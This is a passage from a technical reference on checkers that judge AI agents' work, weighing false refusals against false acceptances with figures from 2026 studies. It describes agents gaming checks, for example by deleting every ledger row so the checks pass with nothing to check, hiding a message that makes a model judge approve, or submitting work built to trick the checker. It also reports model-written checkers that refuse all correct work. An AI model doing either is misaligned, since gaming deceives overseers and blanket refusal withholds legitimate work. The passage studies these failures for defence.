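The ownership rule can still assign fault to the wrong party, because a checker whose parser is too narrow may be unable to read a valid file. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers written by language models, and one of them had this fault. For a task that involved cancelling five restaurant bookings, GPT-5.6-sol, running in the Codex harness, wrote a checker that tried to read the text of the agent's tool calls as JSON, although the task did not require JSON. The calls were written in a Python style, and the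 checker refused all seven correct solutions. Under the ownership rule, this would count as a rejection, and the agent would be sent to repair a correct file.

### What the misfiled verdicts cost

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote their rule down after breaking it. Their catalogue has 69 loops, each with an instruction, a checker and a task with a planted defect. The tasks range from contracts and clinical notes to software repair. Twenty-four of the checkers returned an inconclusive verdict instead of a rejection when the agent produced an empty or garbled file. An agent that wrote broken JSON therefore lost its run, although the checker had already found a fault the agent could have fixed.

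The same mistake distorted the measured error rates. To test the checkers, the researchers took work that each one had accepted and automatically altered it, ruining some versions and changing others harmlessly. Of the 233 altered versions, 84 came back as inconclusive. The analysis excluded these, and the error rate among the rest looked perfect. Seven loops had produced no usable verdict. An earlier version of the measuring program had covered only 34 of the 57 loops because it recognised only one type of checker and skipped the rest without reporting it.

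*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that generates checkers, avoids this trap by counting every missing verdict as an error. It scores the checkers' agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Terminal-Bench, checkers from the harness Pi scored 0.67 on the submissions they judged, the best result of the eight harnesses tested. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 submissions, and counting those as errors lowered the score to 0.05.

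*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, leaves a run unscored if its judge could not decide one of the checks. A benchmark can do that as long as it reports how many runs it left out, but in ordinary use someone still has to accept or refuse the work. *NavHarness* (2026), a harness for agents that move through their surroundings and search them, does the opposite of refusing by default. It lets the agent close the task on an "unknown" verdict and records the result as unresolved in the agent's memory. By the break-even rule, this is reasonable where a false acceptance does little harm, and the label prevents later steps from treating the task as a success.

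### Checks that missing work can satisfy

The tests found 47 faults in checkers that had already passed review. In 34 cases the checker accepted bad work, in 11 it reported a rejection as inconclusive, and in 2 it refused good work. The typical fault was a condition that is met when there is nothing to check.

One task supplied a ledger that did not balance. The checker required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could meet both conditions by deleting all the transactions, since both totals would then be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the checker didn't enforce this.

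Another checker was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched documents for citations that used the law report abbreviations listed in a reference file. When the researchers gave it a document with an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", the checker passed it because "F.3d" was not in the file and the search never found the citation. The checker was therefore more likely to miss invented citations than real ones, since invented citations are more likely to name a law report that isn't in the file.

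Yin and colleagues found the same weakness in an established benchmark. They excluded all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks from their study, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another task, the checker opened a web page and looked for a warning that malicious code would trigger. If the browser failed to start, no warning appeared and the checker passed the work, which is the same fault that Robinson's first railway signals had.

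The remedy is for the checker to confirm that the work exists before it checks the details. The repaired ledger checker has a list of the original transactions and requires all of them to be present. Whoever writes the checker needs some judgement, because one that requires more than the task does will reject good work.

After the repairs, the checkers accepted none of 209 ruined versions. Automatic alterations had produced 171 of these, and five AI agents, which had seen the purpose of each task but not its checker, wrote the other 38. Before the repairs, the agents' versions had exposed 16 faults in the checkers, for instance by keeping the heading of a contract clause but negating the obligation under it.

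The figure of zero offers only limited reassurance, because the researchers had used the same ruined versions to find the faults they repaired. They therefore made no further changes to the checkers and tested them on a new kind of defect. The earlier automatic alterations had emptied a file or overwritten it with filler. The new ones kept the file's structure but removed its content, leaving documents with headings and no text, and programs whose functions did nothing. The checkers accepted 14 of 60 such versions (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of the altered files turned out to meet the task's requirement and were excluded.

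One checker accepted a data processing agreement in which every required clause had a heading but no text. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a checker for operating manuals but had not looked for it in three others of the same design.

The checkers did better on false refusals. They accepted all 62 harmless changes in the original test and all 35 in the later one, although with samples this small the true false-refusal rates could be as high as 5.8% and 9.9%. The harmless changes were also small edits to work that the same checker had already accepted, so they don't show how a checker would judge a different solution to the task.

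People who write checkers may overlook false refusals more easily than false acceptances. Before the automatic tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six faults by reading the checkers and trying examples. Four led to false acceptances, three of which were already listed in the documentation. The other two led to false refusals, and the documentation covered neither. For example, a checker for descriptions of software changes refused the standard exclamation mark that warns of an incompatible change. Six faults are very few, but the proposed explanation is plausible. People who write checkers think about bad work that might slip through, and they cannot document a valid form that never occurred to them.

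### Requiring two checkers to pass

All the checkers in the catalogue apply fixed rules. Some requirements are hard to express as fixed rules, so a designer may want to add a language model as a second checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this only if the work must pass both checkers.

Their argument is short. Any bad work that gets through has passed the original checker, so it would also have got through if that checker had been alone. Adding the second checker can therefore remove false acceptances but cannot create new ones. On the other side, good work that the original checker refuses stays refused, and the second checker may refuse more. If *α* is the share of bad work accepted and *β* the share of good work refused, then

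*α*(both) ≤ *α*(original) and *β*(both) ≥ *β*(original)

Suppose the original checker accepts 10% of bad work and refuses 5% of good work, while the model accepts 20% of bad work and refuses 15% of good work. Requiring both to accept lets through at most 10% of bad work, or 2% if their errors are independent. It also refuses between 15% and 20% of good work, depending on how much their false refusals overlap.

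The inequalities hold however bad the second checker is. Even if its verdicts were random, or an agent hid a message in the work that made it approve, bad work would still have to pass the original checker. If passing either checker were enough, the inequalities would reverse, and an agent could get bad work accepted by manipulating only the second checker. The harness therefore rejects that setting.

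Requiring both checkers to accept a claim is what process plants call one-out-of-two voting, and it has the same drawback of more false trips. An inconclusive verdict from either checker, for instance during an outage, also blocks acceptance. A common-cause failure, such as a blind spot that both checkers share, limits how much the second checker reduces false acceptances.

Two checkers can help expose each other's faults if someone keeps both verdicts and compares them. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people delegate to agents, accepts work only if it passes every checker that applies. One checker tests the database with fixed rules, and another uses a language model to compare the agent's changes with those of a reference solution. After the experiments, the researchers reviewed the cases where the two disagreed and found that some fixed rules were too strict. A log of only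 the combined verdict would have hidden these disagreements.

### Checkers that refuse everything

VerifierBench tests checkers on a much wider range of correct work. A language model receives the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail". Yin and colleagues then run this program on submissions that the model has not seen. The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and have 1,566 correct submissions and 3,427 wrong ones. The correct submissions include a reference solution for each task and 1,344 variants that differ in form or method but meet every requirement. The wrong submissions include 798 attempts to trick the checker.

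The study compared 19 models in the same harness. Every model's checkers were better at refusing wrong work (79.2% to 96.3% refused, depending on the model) than at accepting correct work (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). GPT-6 Astra did best overall, refusing 94.6% of wrong submissions and accepting 67.4% of correct ones. A low rate of false acceptances can be misleading, because the checker may also refuse most correct work. For example, on tasks where the checker examines what the agent did to a system, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted none of the trick submissions, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the correct ones.

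Most false refusals came from checkers that returned "fail" for every submission for their task, right or wrong. In archived records for nine of the models, these checkers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false refusals. The division was also sharp in one of four test conditions for a separate batch of checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, where 123 of 222 checkers accepted every correct submission, 76 accepted none, and only 23 accepted some.

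Repeated attempts are little use against a checker of this kind, because it will refuse the new version as it refused the old. Yin and colleagues did not test repeated attempts, but their figures give a rough idea of the effect. In the condition just described, the checkers refused 36% of correct submissions on average. If each refusal were independent, three correct submissions in a row would all be refused about 5% of the time. But a third of the checkers accepted no correct submission, so the actual rate would be at least a third.

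An agent can sometimes get past such a checker by accident. In a task to repair Django, a widely used web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that refused any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The task had no such rule, and all four correct submissions changed a file of that name. The model had tested the checker with a repair in a different file, which the checker accepted. An agent that learned why its correct repair had failed could move it to that file. Without the reason, it could only guess what to change and might break the repair.

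A refusal from a population of checkers like this one is also weak evidence that the work is wrong. Suppose 70% of an agent's submissions are correct, 34% of the checkers refuse everything, and the rest make no mistakes. The checkers then refuse about 54% of all submissions, and 44% of the refused ones are correct. That is below the 0.95 threshold for accepting the migrated customer records in the earlier example, so that work should still be refused. It is above the 0.20 threshold for the outage instructions, so overruling the checker there would do less harm on average than obeying it.

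Zhang and colleagues report a similar tendency, although their study shares three authors with VerifierBench, so it is not fully independent. Their system's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. People also write tests that are too strict. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. However, Zhang and colleagues found that official checkers tend to err towards accepting wrong work.

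### How checkers come to refuse good work

Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 faulty checkers written by GPT-6 Astra and the records of how the model wrote them. They chose these cases to explain the failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is. Each checker enforced a rule that was not in the task. In a banking task, the checker's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query, and the checker refused all nine correct submissions because they used that query. In a retail task, the checker had to recognise three office items in an order, but its list of office words did not include "headphones", so it counted only two and refused all nine correct submissions.

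Testing had not caught these faults. For eight of the checkers, the model had tried only solutions that the faulty rule allowed. For the other eight, it had never seen a correct solution pass, and it admitted this in its final message. An agent's admission that it has not finished is usually reliable, so a harness could have held back those eight checkers based on the message alone.

More reasoning did not improve the checkers overall, and it often left the model with no code runs to test them. The model could run code in the task environment 20 times per task. It exceeded this limit in 4 of 127 tasks at low effort and in 77 at high effort.

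Some of the refusals were really inconclusive verdicts. In a task to exchange a pair of earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a checker meant to replay the correct exchange and compare the result with the agent's, but the model never got the replay to work. The finished checker refused all nine correct submissions, and the record shows that, at least for the reference solution, it had no usable result to compare. In a different harness, the same model carried out the exchange first and saved the result. The checker it wrote there accepted all nine correct submissions and refused all eight wrong ones.

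VerifierBench uses two verdicts, "pass" and "fail", so a checker that can't complete its comparison has no way to report that. If its programmer has applied the refusal default inside it, the checker reports an internal error as an ordinary "fail". The harness then sends the agent back to work, and the ownership rule can't help, because the checker's output doesn't identify the file or the step that went wrong.

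### What a refusal should record

Even a correct refusal can mislead if the log omits what happened before it. One of the loops in *Bounded Loops* used up all its attempts on every run and reported that the agent had failed. The agent had never started work, because the harness had withheld a setting that the agent's program needed and the program exited without doing anything. The log would have looked the same if the agent had tried and failed four times.

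In another experiment, one of four commercial agents failed every task while the others succeeded at the first attempt. The harness had not given that agent permission to write files, and the agent also treated a different folder as its workspace. The checker was right to refuse the unchanged files, but the researchers nearly published the result as a weakness of the agent. They now log whether the agent ran, along with the checker's verdict, command, exit code and the end of its output.

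To make a broken checker visible, the record of a refusal should contain at least the following:

- whether the agent ran, and which files it changed
- whether the checker rejected the work or could not judge it
- the rule that the work broke, or the file or step that stopped the check
- which version of which checker gave the verdict
- whether that version has ever accepted a solution known to be correct

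The harness should fill in the checker's identity itself. An earlier version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness had the checker supply its own name, so a faulty or dishonest checker could have put a false one in the log.

The last entry on the list would expose most of the checkers that refuse everything. *CoworkerBench* requires that a run known to be good pass every check, and that about seven deliberately wrong runs per task each fail the checks written for them, before the checks are used. Zhang and colleagues test each new checker only for crashes and for accepting work known to be wrong, so a checker that refuses everything passes. They designed their system for tasks that arrive without a correct solution, so they have none to try. In such cases, developers should note in the record that nobody has yet seen the checker accept correct work, so that anyone reading a refusal knows it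 is weak evidence that the work is wrong.

Seeing a checker accept one solution is not enough either. The Django checker accepted the repair its author tried, then refused four others. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every rule in a checker to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment, and testing it with variations that those sources allow. They have not measured how well this works. But if the log records the reason for a refusal as "changes a file named `__init__.py`", a developer can check the task and see that it has no such rule.

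## A final check on customer-service agents

A company that uses customer-service agents can add a safeguard that takes little compute. When a conversation ends, a language model reads the last few messages and decides whether the job looks finished. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested such a check on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and counted how much wrong work and how much correct work it refused. A company can use both counts to calculate when refusing does more good than harm.

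### How the check worked

The main experiment used 16 retail tasks, such as changing an order or exchanging an item, and six language models: the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek V4, the Air and Flash versions of GLM-4, Qwen Turbo and Claude Haiku. Each model attempted each task up to three times in each of seven setups. The baseline setup gave the agent only the task and its tools. Another setup added only the final check and produced 229 runs.

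After the conversation ends, the model that played the agent checks the completion claim. It receives at most the last eight messages, up to 300 characters of each, and cannot look at the shop's database. The system refuses the claim if the model's answer contains the word "INCOMPLETE" and accepts it otherwise. The agent gets no second attempt. The benchmark has already scored the outcome by then, so the researchers could tell which refusals were right.

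This rule accepts claims by default rather than refusing them. If the checker's answer breaks off early or makes no sense, it probably won't contain the word "INCOMPLETE", so the claim goes through.

| | Wrong outcomes refused | Correct outcomes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In retail, the check let 54 wrong outcomes through. Six had no completion claim, so 48 were false acceptances. The false-pass rate, the share of all runs that end with wrong work accepted, was therefore 21.0%. Accepting every claim in the same runs would have raised it to 57.2%, close to the baseline's 58.3%.

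The airline figures come from a small pilot with five models, six tasks and 58 checked runs. The refusals lowered the false-pass rate by 43 percentage points, to at most 28%. The check caught the same share of wrong outcomes as in retail but refused a much larger share of correct ones. But there were only 17 correct outcomes, so the true rate of false refusals could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

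The check cost very little. On tasks that change the shop's records, runs with the check cost an average of $0.0079 more than baseline runs. Most of that difference comes from Claude Haiku, whose conversations happened to be about twice as expensive in this setup. In the models with usable records, the check itself accounted for less than 1% of the tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested a full package that combined the check with a plan, a repair step, memory and other controls. It avoided only slightly more false passes (49.8 percentage points, compared with 48.4 for the check alone) at twelve times the additional cost.

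Passing the check is still weak evidence that the work is correct. Before the check, 41% of the retail claims were correct. Of the 124 claims it accepted, 76 (61%) were correct.

### The missing cost in the value formula

To compare setups, Zhang, Xu and Chen calculate how much each is worth per run, relative to the baseline:

*V* × Δ*P* + *L* × Δ*F* − Δ*C*

Here Δ*P* is the increase in the share of runs with a correct outcome, Δ*F* is the reduction in the false-pass rate, and Δ*C* is the additional cost of running the models. *V* is the value of a correct outcome, and *L* is the loss from a false pass, written as *A* in the break-even rule. The study averages the results over *V* values of $1, $5 and $20, once with *L* at $2 and once with *L* at $200.

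For tasks that change the shop's records, the check has a Δ*P* of 0.0655, a Δ*F* of 0.4838 and a Δ*C* of $0.0079. It is worth $1.53 per run if a false pass costs $2, and $97.31 if a false pass costs $200. However, the check runs after the benchmark has scored the outcome, so it cannot have made more outcomes correct. The 6.55-percentage-point gain in Δ*P* must come from other differences between the runs. Without that gain, the check is worth $0.96 and $96.75 per run, respectively.

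Another setup gave the agent a plan that someone had written for the task in advance. This setup was worth $1.97 at the lower loss and $35.13 at the higher one. Helping the agent do the job properly is therefore worth more than checking its work afterwards when mistakes are cheap, but less when they are expensive.

However, the formula counts a run as a success whenever the outcome is correct, even if the check refused it, so it doesn't penalize false refusals. A program that refused every claim would need no language model and would avoid every false pass, so it would score higher than the real check for any positive *L*. Zhang, Xu and Chen acknowledge that the harm from withholding correct work must be accounted for separately.

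The calculations from here on are this reference's own. Let *H* be the share of all runs in which the check refuses correct work, and *R* the loss from each such refusal. The formula then becomes

*V* × Δ*P* + *A* × Δ*F* − *R* × *H* − Δ*C*

Since the check cannot change the outcome, Δ*P* is zero, and its cost of less than a cent is negligible. In the retail runs, it prevented 83 false acceptances and caused 16 false refusals. It is therefore worth running if 83*A* is greater than 16*R*, or if a false refusal costs less than about 5.2 times as much as a false acceptance. In the airline pilot, the limit is 25/7, or about 3.6 times.

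A false refusal will usually cost less than that limit, but one of the study's scenarios exceeds it. If refusing correct work loses its entire value, *R* equals *V*. With *V* at $20 and *L* at $2, a false refusal then costs ten times as much as a false acceptance. Over the 229 retail runs, the check would save 83 × $2 = $166 and lose 16 × $20 = $320.

Only 61% of the accepted claims were correct, so under the break-even rule it is better to refuse those too if a false acceptance does more than 76/48, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a false refusal. With agents this unreliable, the check's verdict should affect the decision only if a false refusal does between about 0.6 and 5.2 times as much harm as a false acceptance. Below that range it is better to refuse every claim, and above it to accept every claim.

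### When the agent is usually right

The agents in this experiment were much less reliable than many current ones. In the leaderboard runs that Advani collected, about 88% of the retail claims were correct, compared with 41% here. With a more reliable agent, the checker has fewer wrong claims to catch and more correct ones it could refuse by mistake.

Suppose that the same retail check examines 1,000 claims from an agent that is right 95% of the time. Of the 950 correct claims, it refuses 16/92, or about 165. Of the 50 wrong ones, it refuses 83/137, or about 30. The check now pays only if a false acceptance costs more than 165/30, or about 5.5 times, as much as a false refusal. (Leaving out the six wrong outcomes that came without a claim would lower this figure slightly.)

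In the original experiment, the check was worth using as long as a false acceptance did at least about a fifth as much harm as a false refusal. Both calculations use the same error rates for the checker and differ only in the agent.

Suppose holding back a finished exchange costs a shop $4 in staff time and annoyance. The check is then worth having only if an undetected wrong outcome costs more than about $22. That may be true of a refund to the wrong account but probably not of a water bottle in the wrong colour.

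The refusals also become less informative. In the experiment, 16 of the 99 refused claims were correct. With the better agent, about 165 of 195 refused claims (85%) would be correct. Staff who found that most refusals were unnecessary might start to ignore them, as plant operators may bypass a safety function that keeps tripping for no reason.

In general, let *q* be the share of claims that are correct, *f* the share of correct claims that the checker refuses, and *c* the share of wrong claims that it refuses. Acting on the checker's refusals costs less than accepting everything if

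*A*/*R* > *q*/(1 − *q*) × *f*/*c*

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the agent is correct, and the second describes the checker. As the agent's reliability rises from 95% to 99%, the odds rise from 19 to 99, so the checker's *f*/*c* would have to fall by a factor of about five to keep the same break-even point. If the two errors are equally bad, the retail check is worthwhile only when the agent is right less than about 78% of the time.

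The formula also covers a checker that returns no verdict, for example because its server is down. If the outage is unrelated to the quality of the work, it affects correct and wrong claims equally, so *f*/*c* is 1. For the 95% agent, refusing those claims is then worthwhile only if a false acceptance costs more than 19 times as much as a false refusal. For the retail agents from the experiment, the threshold is 0.7 times. A refusal default that suited a company's first agents may therefore cost more than it saves after an upgrade, even if the default and the tasks stay the same.

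All of this assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same as the agent improves, but the study's results by model suggest that they may not. The check refused only 8 of the 32 wrong claims made by the two most accurate agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 75 of the 99 made by the other four. A better agent's mistakes may leave fewer traces in the last eight messages. But each model checked its own work, so the DeepSeek models may instead have been more lenient checkers.

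If the check caught only a quarter of the 95% agent's wrong claims and still refused 17% of the correct ones, a false acceptance would have to be about 13 times as harmful as a false refusal for the check to be worthwhile. The published results do not break down false refusals by model. The DeepSeek models may also have refused correct work less often, which would lower the ratio of 13.

### Refusing after the refund

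Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that a refusal at the end of a run can leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place. The value formula still counts the whole loss *L* as avoided each time the check refuses wrong work.

How much loss a refusal prevents depends on what the company does next. If someone contacts the customer the same day and corrects the order, the refusal may prevent nearly all of the loss. If nobody reads the log, it prevents only the loss that telling the customer everything was fine would have caused.

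Suppose refusing prevents half of the loss on average. The retail check with the original agents is then worthwhile unless a false refusal is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false acceptance, instead of 5.2 times. With the 95% agent, the check is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least about 11 times as bad as a false refusal, instead of 5.5 times.

A false refusal also leaves the agent's changes in place. For example, a customer's exchange has gone through, but the company's system lists it as unfinished. If an employee repeats the exchange, the customer may receive two parcels. A check that ran before the refund or exchange would avoid both problems, but it would have to evaluate a proposed action rather than a finished conversation.

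### Checkers that can read the requirements

The retail check had very little information. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software and data tasks, gave its checkers much more. Three models divide the work. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits the files, and a checker compares the result with the requirements. The checker can read the files and the executor's test logs, but the operating system prevents it from changing the files or running its own tests.

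In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini filled the three roles in all 27 possible combinations, and each combination ran three times on each of 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced a verdict that Kim and colleagues could compare with a fixed grading script. The checkers accepted 384 of the 778 failing submissions (49.4%) and refused 20 of the 305 passing ones (6.6%). On tasks whose grading scripts had passed an additional audit, the checkers still accepted 38.7% of failing submissions, so faulty scripts are unlikely to explain the result.

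Some of the checkers approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. People who took the same role were no stricter. In 11 sessions, three people shared a task under the same restrictions, and the team accepted its own work every time. The work later passed an average of 60% of the grading script's checks.

The choice of checker model made a large difference. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 36% of failing work and refused 3% of passing work, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 77% and refused 19%. Gemini was worse on both errors, so GPT-5.4 Mini is the better choice however the two errors are weighted.

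The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or a checker that had not finished. A refusal default would count these runs as refusals, lowering the false-acceptance rate from 49.4% to 22.3%. The lower rate divides the 384 false acceptances by 778 + 942, which treats all 942 submissions as failing work. The default would wrongly refuse any that were correct, and the 22.3% does not account for those errors.

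The table applies the general formula to the three sets of error rates. For each set, it lists how many times as harmful a false acceptance must be as a false refusal before it is worth acting on the checker's refusals.

| Share of the agent's claims that are correct | Retail check | Airline check | TeamBench checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 5.5 | 12.8 | 2.5 |
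| 99% | 28 | 67 | 13 |

The TeamBench checkers catch a smaller share of wrong work than the retail check (51% compared with 61%), but they are worth using at lower loss ratios because they refuse so little correct work. When an agent is reliable, most of its claims are correct, so even a modest false-refusal rate produces many false refusals. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison does not establish that access to the requirements caused the lower false-refusal rate.

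### Stricter and more lenient judges

A designer can also change the balance between the two errors by choosing a different judge model. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied this with investment-banking tasks, where agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Each task has a rubric, a list of 67 to 128 pass-or-fail requirements. Two bankers independently judged all 2,464 requirements across 24 tasks, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The agents' work met 66.3% of the requirements.

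The researchers' checker, Gandalf, is also an agent. It works on a copy of the files, chooses which to open, and runs code to inspect details such as the formulas in a spreadsheet. The table compares Gandalf's errors when it runs on each of three models, averaged over three passes through all the requirements. The figures for the two GPT models combine the Gemini counts with the differences that Dücker and colleagues report.

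| Judge model | Unmet requirements accepted | Met requirements refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 115 (13.8%) | 111 (6.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 (4.5%) | 156 (9.5%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 22 (2.7%) | 266 (16.3%) |

Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol as the judge removed 92 false acceptances but added 155 false refusals. The study's main accuracy score, F1, hardly changed (0.864 for Gemini and 0.849 for GPT-6.1-Sol, a difference that could be due to chance). F1 weights the two errors equally, so someone who chose a judge by that score alone would not notice that Gemini accepts five times as many unmet requirements as GPT-6.1-Sol.

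Switching to GPT-6.1-Sol is worthwhile if a false acceptance does more than 155/92, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a false refusal. That threshold would have been about 16 if the agents had met 95% of the requirements and the error rates had stayed the same. GPT-5.4 is a better trade-off, with 78 fewer false acceptances than Gemini and 44 more false refusals. Switching to it is worthwhile even if a false acceptance does only 0.6 times as much harm as a false refusal, although a pass through the dataset costs $49.46 instead of $9.81.

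Instructions can also change how strict a checker is. When the researchers gave Gandalf a page of banking conventions and advice on inspecting the files, it judged requirements unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It found more of the real faults but also raised more false alarms, with no clear change in F1. A company that edits its checker's prompt may therefore make the checker stricter without meaning to, and would notice only by counting both missed faults and false alarms.

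Which error is worse also depends on how people use the verdicts. Dücker and colleagues note that when verdicts are used as rewards to train an agent, a false acceptance can reinforce faulty work, while a false refusal can slow learning but does not reward failure. They measured neither effect. In training, nobody is waiting for the refused work, which is a reason to tolerate more false refusals there than in customer service.

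These rates apply to single requirements, whereas the retail and TeamBench rates apply to whole tasks. Suppose a system accepted a task only if Gandalf judged every requirement met. The median task has 104 requirements. With Gemini 3 Flash refusing 6.8% of the met ones, flawless work on a task of that size would pass less than once in a thousand attempts if the errors were independent. The pass rate would be higher if the errors clustered in a few tasks, but this rule would still refuse a great deal of good work.

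## Refusal followed by another attempt

Zhang, Xu and Chen tested a check at the end of the run, but most agent systems send refused work back, usually with a reason, and the agent tries again. The effect of a refusal then depends on the next attempt. The agent may repair a real fault, redo finished work, or replace a correct result with a wrong one that the checker accepts.

### A check that ignores the agent's account

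*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for agents that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets, calendars and email. The agent works mostly through code, reading and writing the files and databases behind the applications instead of clicking on the screen. When it declares the task finished, the harness starts a separate checker, also a language model. The checker gets the user's exact instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, the agent's plan or the expected answer. It can run commands and read files, but the harness disables its editor.

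The checker has to find the file or database that the instruction names and base its verdict on that. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy was in the downloads folder, but the calendar contained only eight events, so the checker refused the claim. After a refusal, the harness tells the agent what is missing and sends it back to work, for up to three rounds.

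Yang and colleagues ran this harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. In three tasks, the agent never declared that it had finished. The table compares the checker's last verdict on the other 105 with the benchmark's grading.

| Last verdict | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Refused | 1 | 8 |

The checker ended up refusing one of 29 correct results (3.4%), although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 17%. The table also leaves out earlier rounds, so a correct result that the checker refused and then accepted in the next round is counted only as an acceptance.

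The checker accepted 68 of 76 imperfect results. Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of the benchmark's failures to faults that such a check should have caught, such as work saved in the wrong place. Most of the others were wrong values or misread instructions. The checker worked from the same documents as the agent and tended to interpret them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer. This is another common-cause failure, even though the checker had never read the agent's reasoning.

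The harness sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and six of those ended fully correct. When Yang and colleagues switched the check off, the share of fully solved tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks that could be due to chance. The average score with partial credit fell from 61.6% to 57.5%.

### Eight cells out of 21

A second attempt is most useful when the agent has stopped early and the checker can tell exactly what is missing. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *StructAgent* from their own harness for desktop tasks. The agent had to fill a spreadsheet with the host cities of three machine learning conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. It claimed to be done after filling eight. The checker examined the required cells, refused the claim and kept the task open. It accepted the agent's later claim once all 21 cells contained a city.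 A baseline agent without this check looked up some cities correctly but left many cells blank, pasted a search query into one of them and ran out of steps.

StructAgent treats every requirement as pending until its checker has evidence for it. The checker can run a small test, such as searching a file for a phrase, which returns "true", "false" or no result. If the test returns no result, the checker judges from what is on the screen. If it is still uncertain, the requirement keeps its previous status, so StructAgent counts an unclear requirement as neither progress nor failure.

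After a refusal, StructAgent can make a new plan, repeat the step, request another check, repair the environment or hand the task to a person, depending on what went wrong. This works only if the refusal was correct. In 354 runs graded by the benchmark, a checker that used only screenshots marked 67% of the finished tasks as complete, while StructAgent's checker, which could also test files and application data, marked 81%. StructAgent's checker would still have sent the agent back to work on about a fifth of the tasks it had finished.

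### The retry arithmetic

False refusals obviously cost extra attempts. They can also make the accepted results worse, as follows from a formula that Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive for agents that retry until a checker accepts. Let *g* be the probability that an attempt is correct. As before, let *α* be the share of wrong work that the checker accepts and *β* the share of correct work that it refuses. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

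- The work is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability *g*(1 − *β*).
- The work is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − *g*)*α*.
- The checker refuses the work, and the agent tries again.

The probability that an attempt ends the task is the sum of the first two:

*s* = *g*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *g*)*α*

The agent needs 1/*s* attempts on average, and the share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − *g*)*α*/*s*.

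Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 20% of wrong work. If the checker refuses 10% of correct work, *s* is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. The agent needs 1.6 attempts on average, and 0.08/0.62 = 12.9% of the accepted results are wrong. If the checker refuses 50% of correct work, *s* falls to 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. The agent needs 2.6 attempts on average, and 21.1% of the accepted results are wrong. The table extends the example to other rates.

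| Correct work refused | Accepted results that are wrong | Attempts per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 12.9% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 16.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 21.1% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 12.5 |

In every row, the agent produces 400 wrong results in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts 80 of them. The number of correct results it accepts falls from 540 at a false-refusal rate of 10% to 300 at 50%. A false refusal discards a correct result and makes the agent try again, with a 40% chance of getting it wrong and, if it does, a 20% chance that the checker will miss the error.

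At a false-refusal rate of 80%, the checker accepts correct and wrong work equally often. The accepted results are no better than the agent's first attempts, of which 40% are wrong, and each one takes five attempts on average. Above 80%, the accepted results are worse than the first attempts.

Retrying also weakens the argument for requiring approval from two checkers. The second checker still cannot increase the share of wrong submissions that get through, but an agent that retries makes more submissions per task. If the first checker accepts 10% of wrong work and refuses 5% of correct work, 6.6% of the same agent's accepted results are wrong. Adding a second checker that accepts 90% of wrong work and only 50% of correct work, with independent errors, reduces the share of wrong submissions accepted from 10% to 9%. However, the share of accepted results that are wrong rises to 11.2%, and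 the average number of attempts rises from 1.6 to 3.1.

The break-even rule also changes. It assumed that refusing unfinished work avoids the whole loss *A*, but a refused agent may come back with another wrong result that the checker accepts. If *C* is the cost of an attempt and *q* the share of accepted results that are wrong, the expected loss from refusing is *C*/*s* + *qA*. Accepting the present claim has the lower expected loss when the probability *p* that it is correct satisfies

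*p* > 1 − *q* − *C*/(*sA*)

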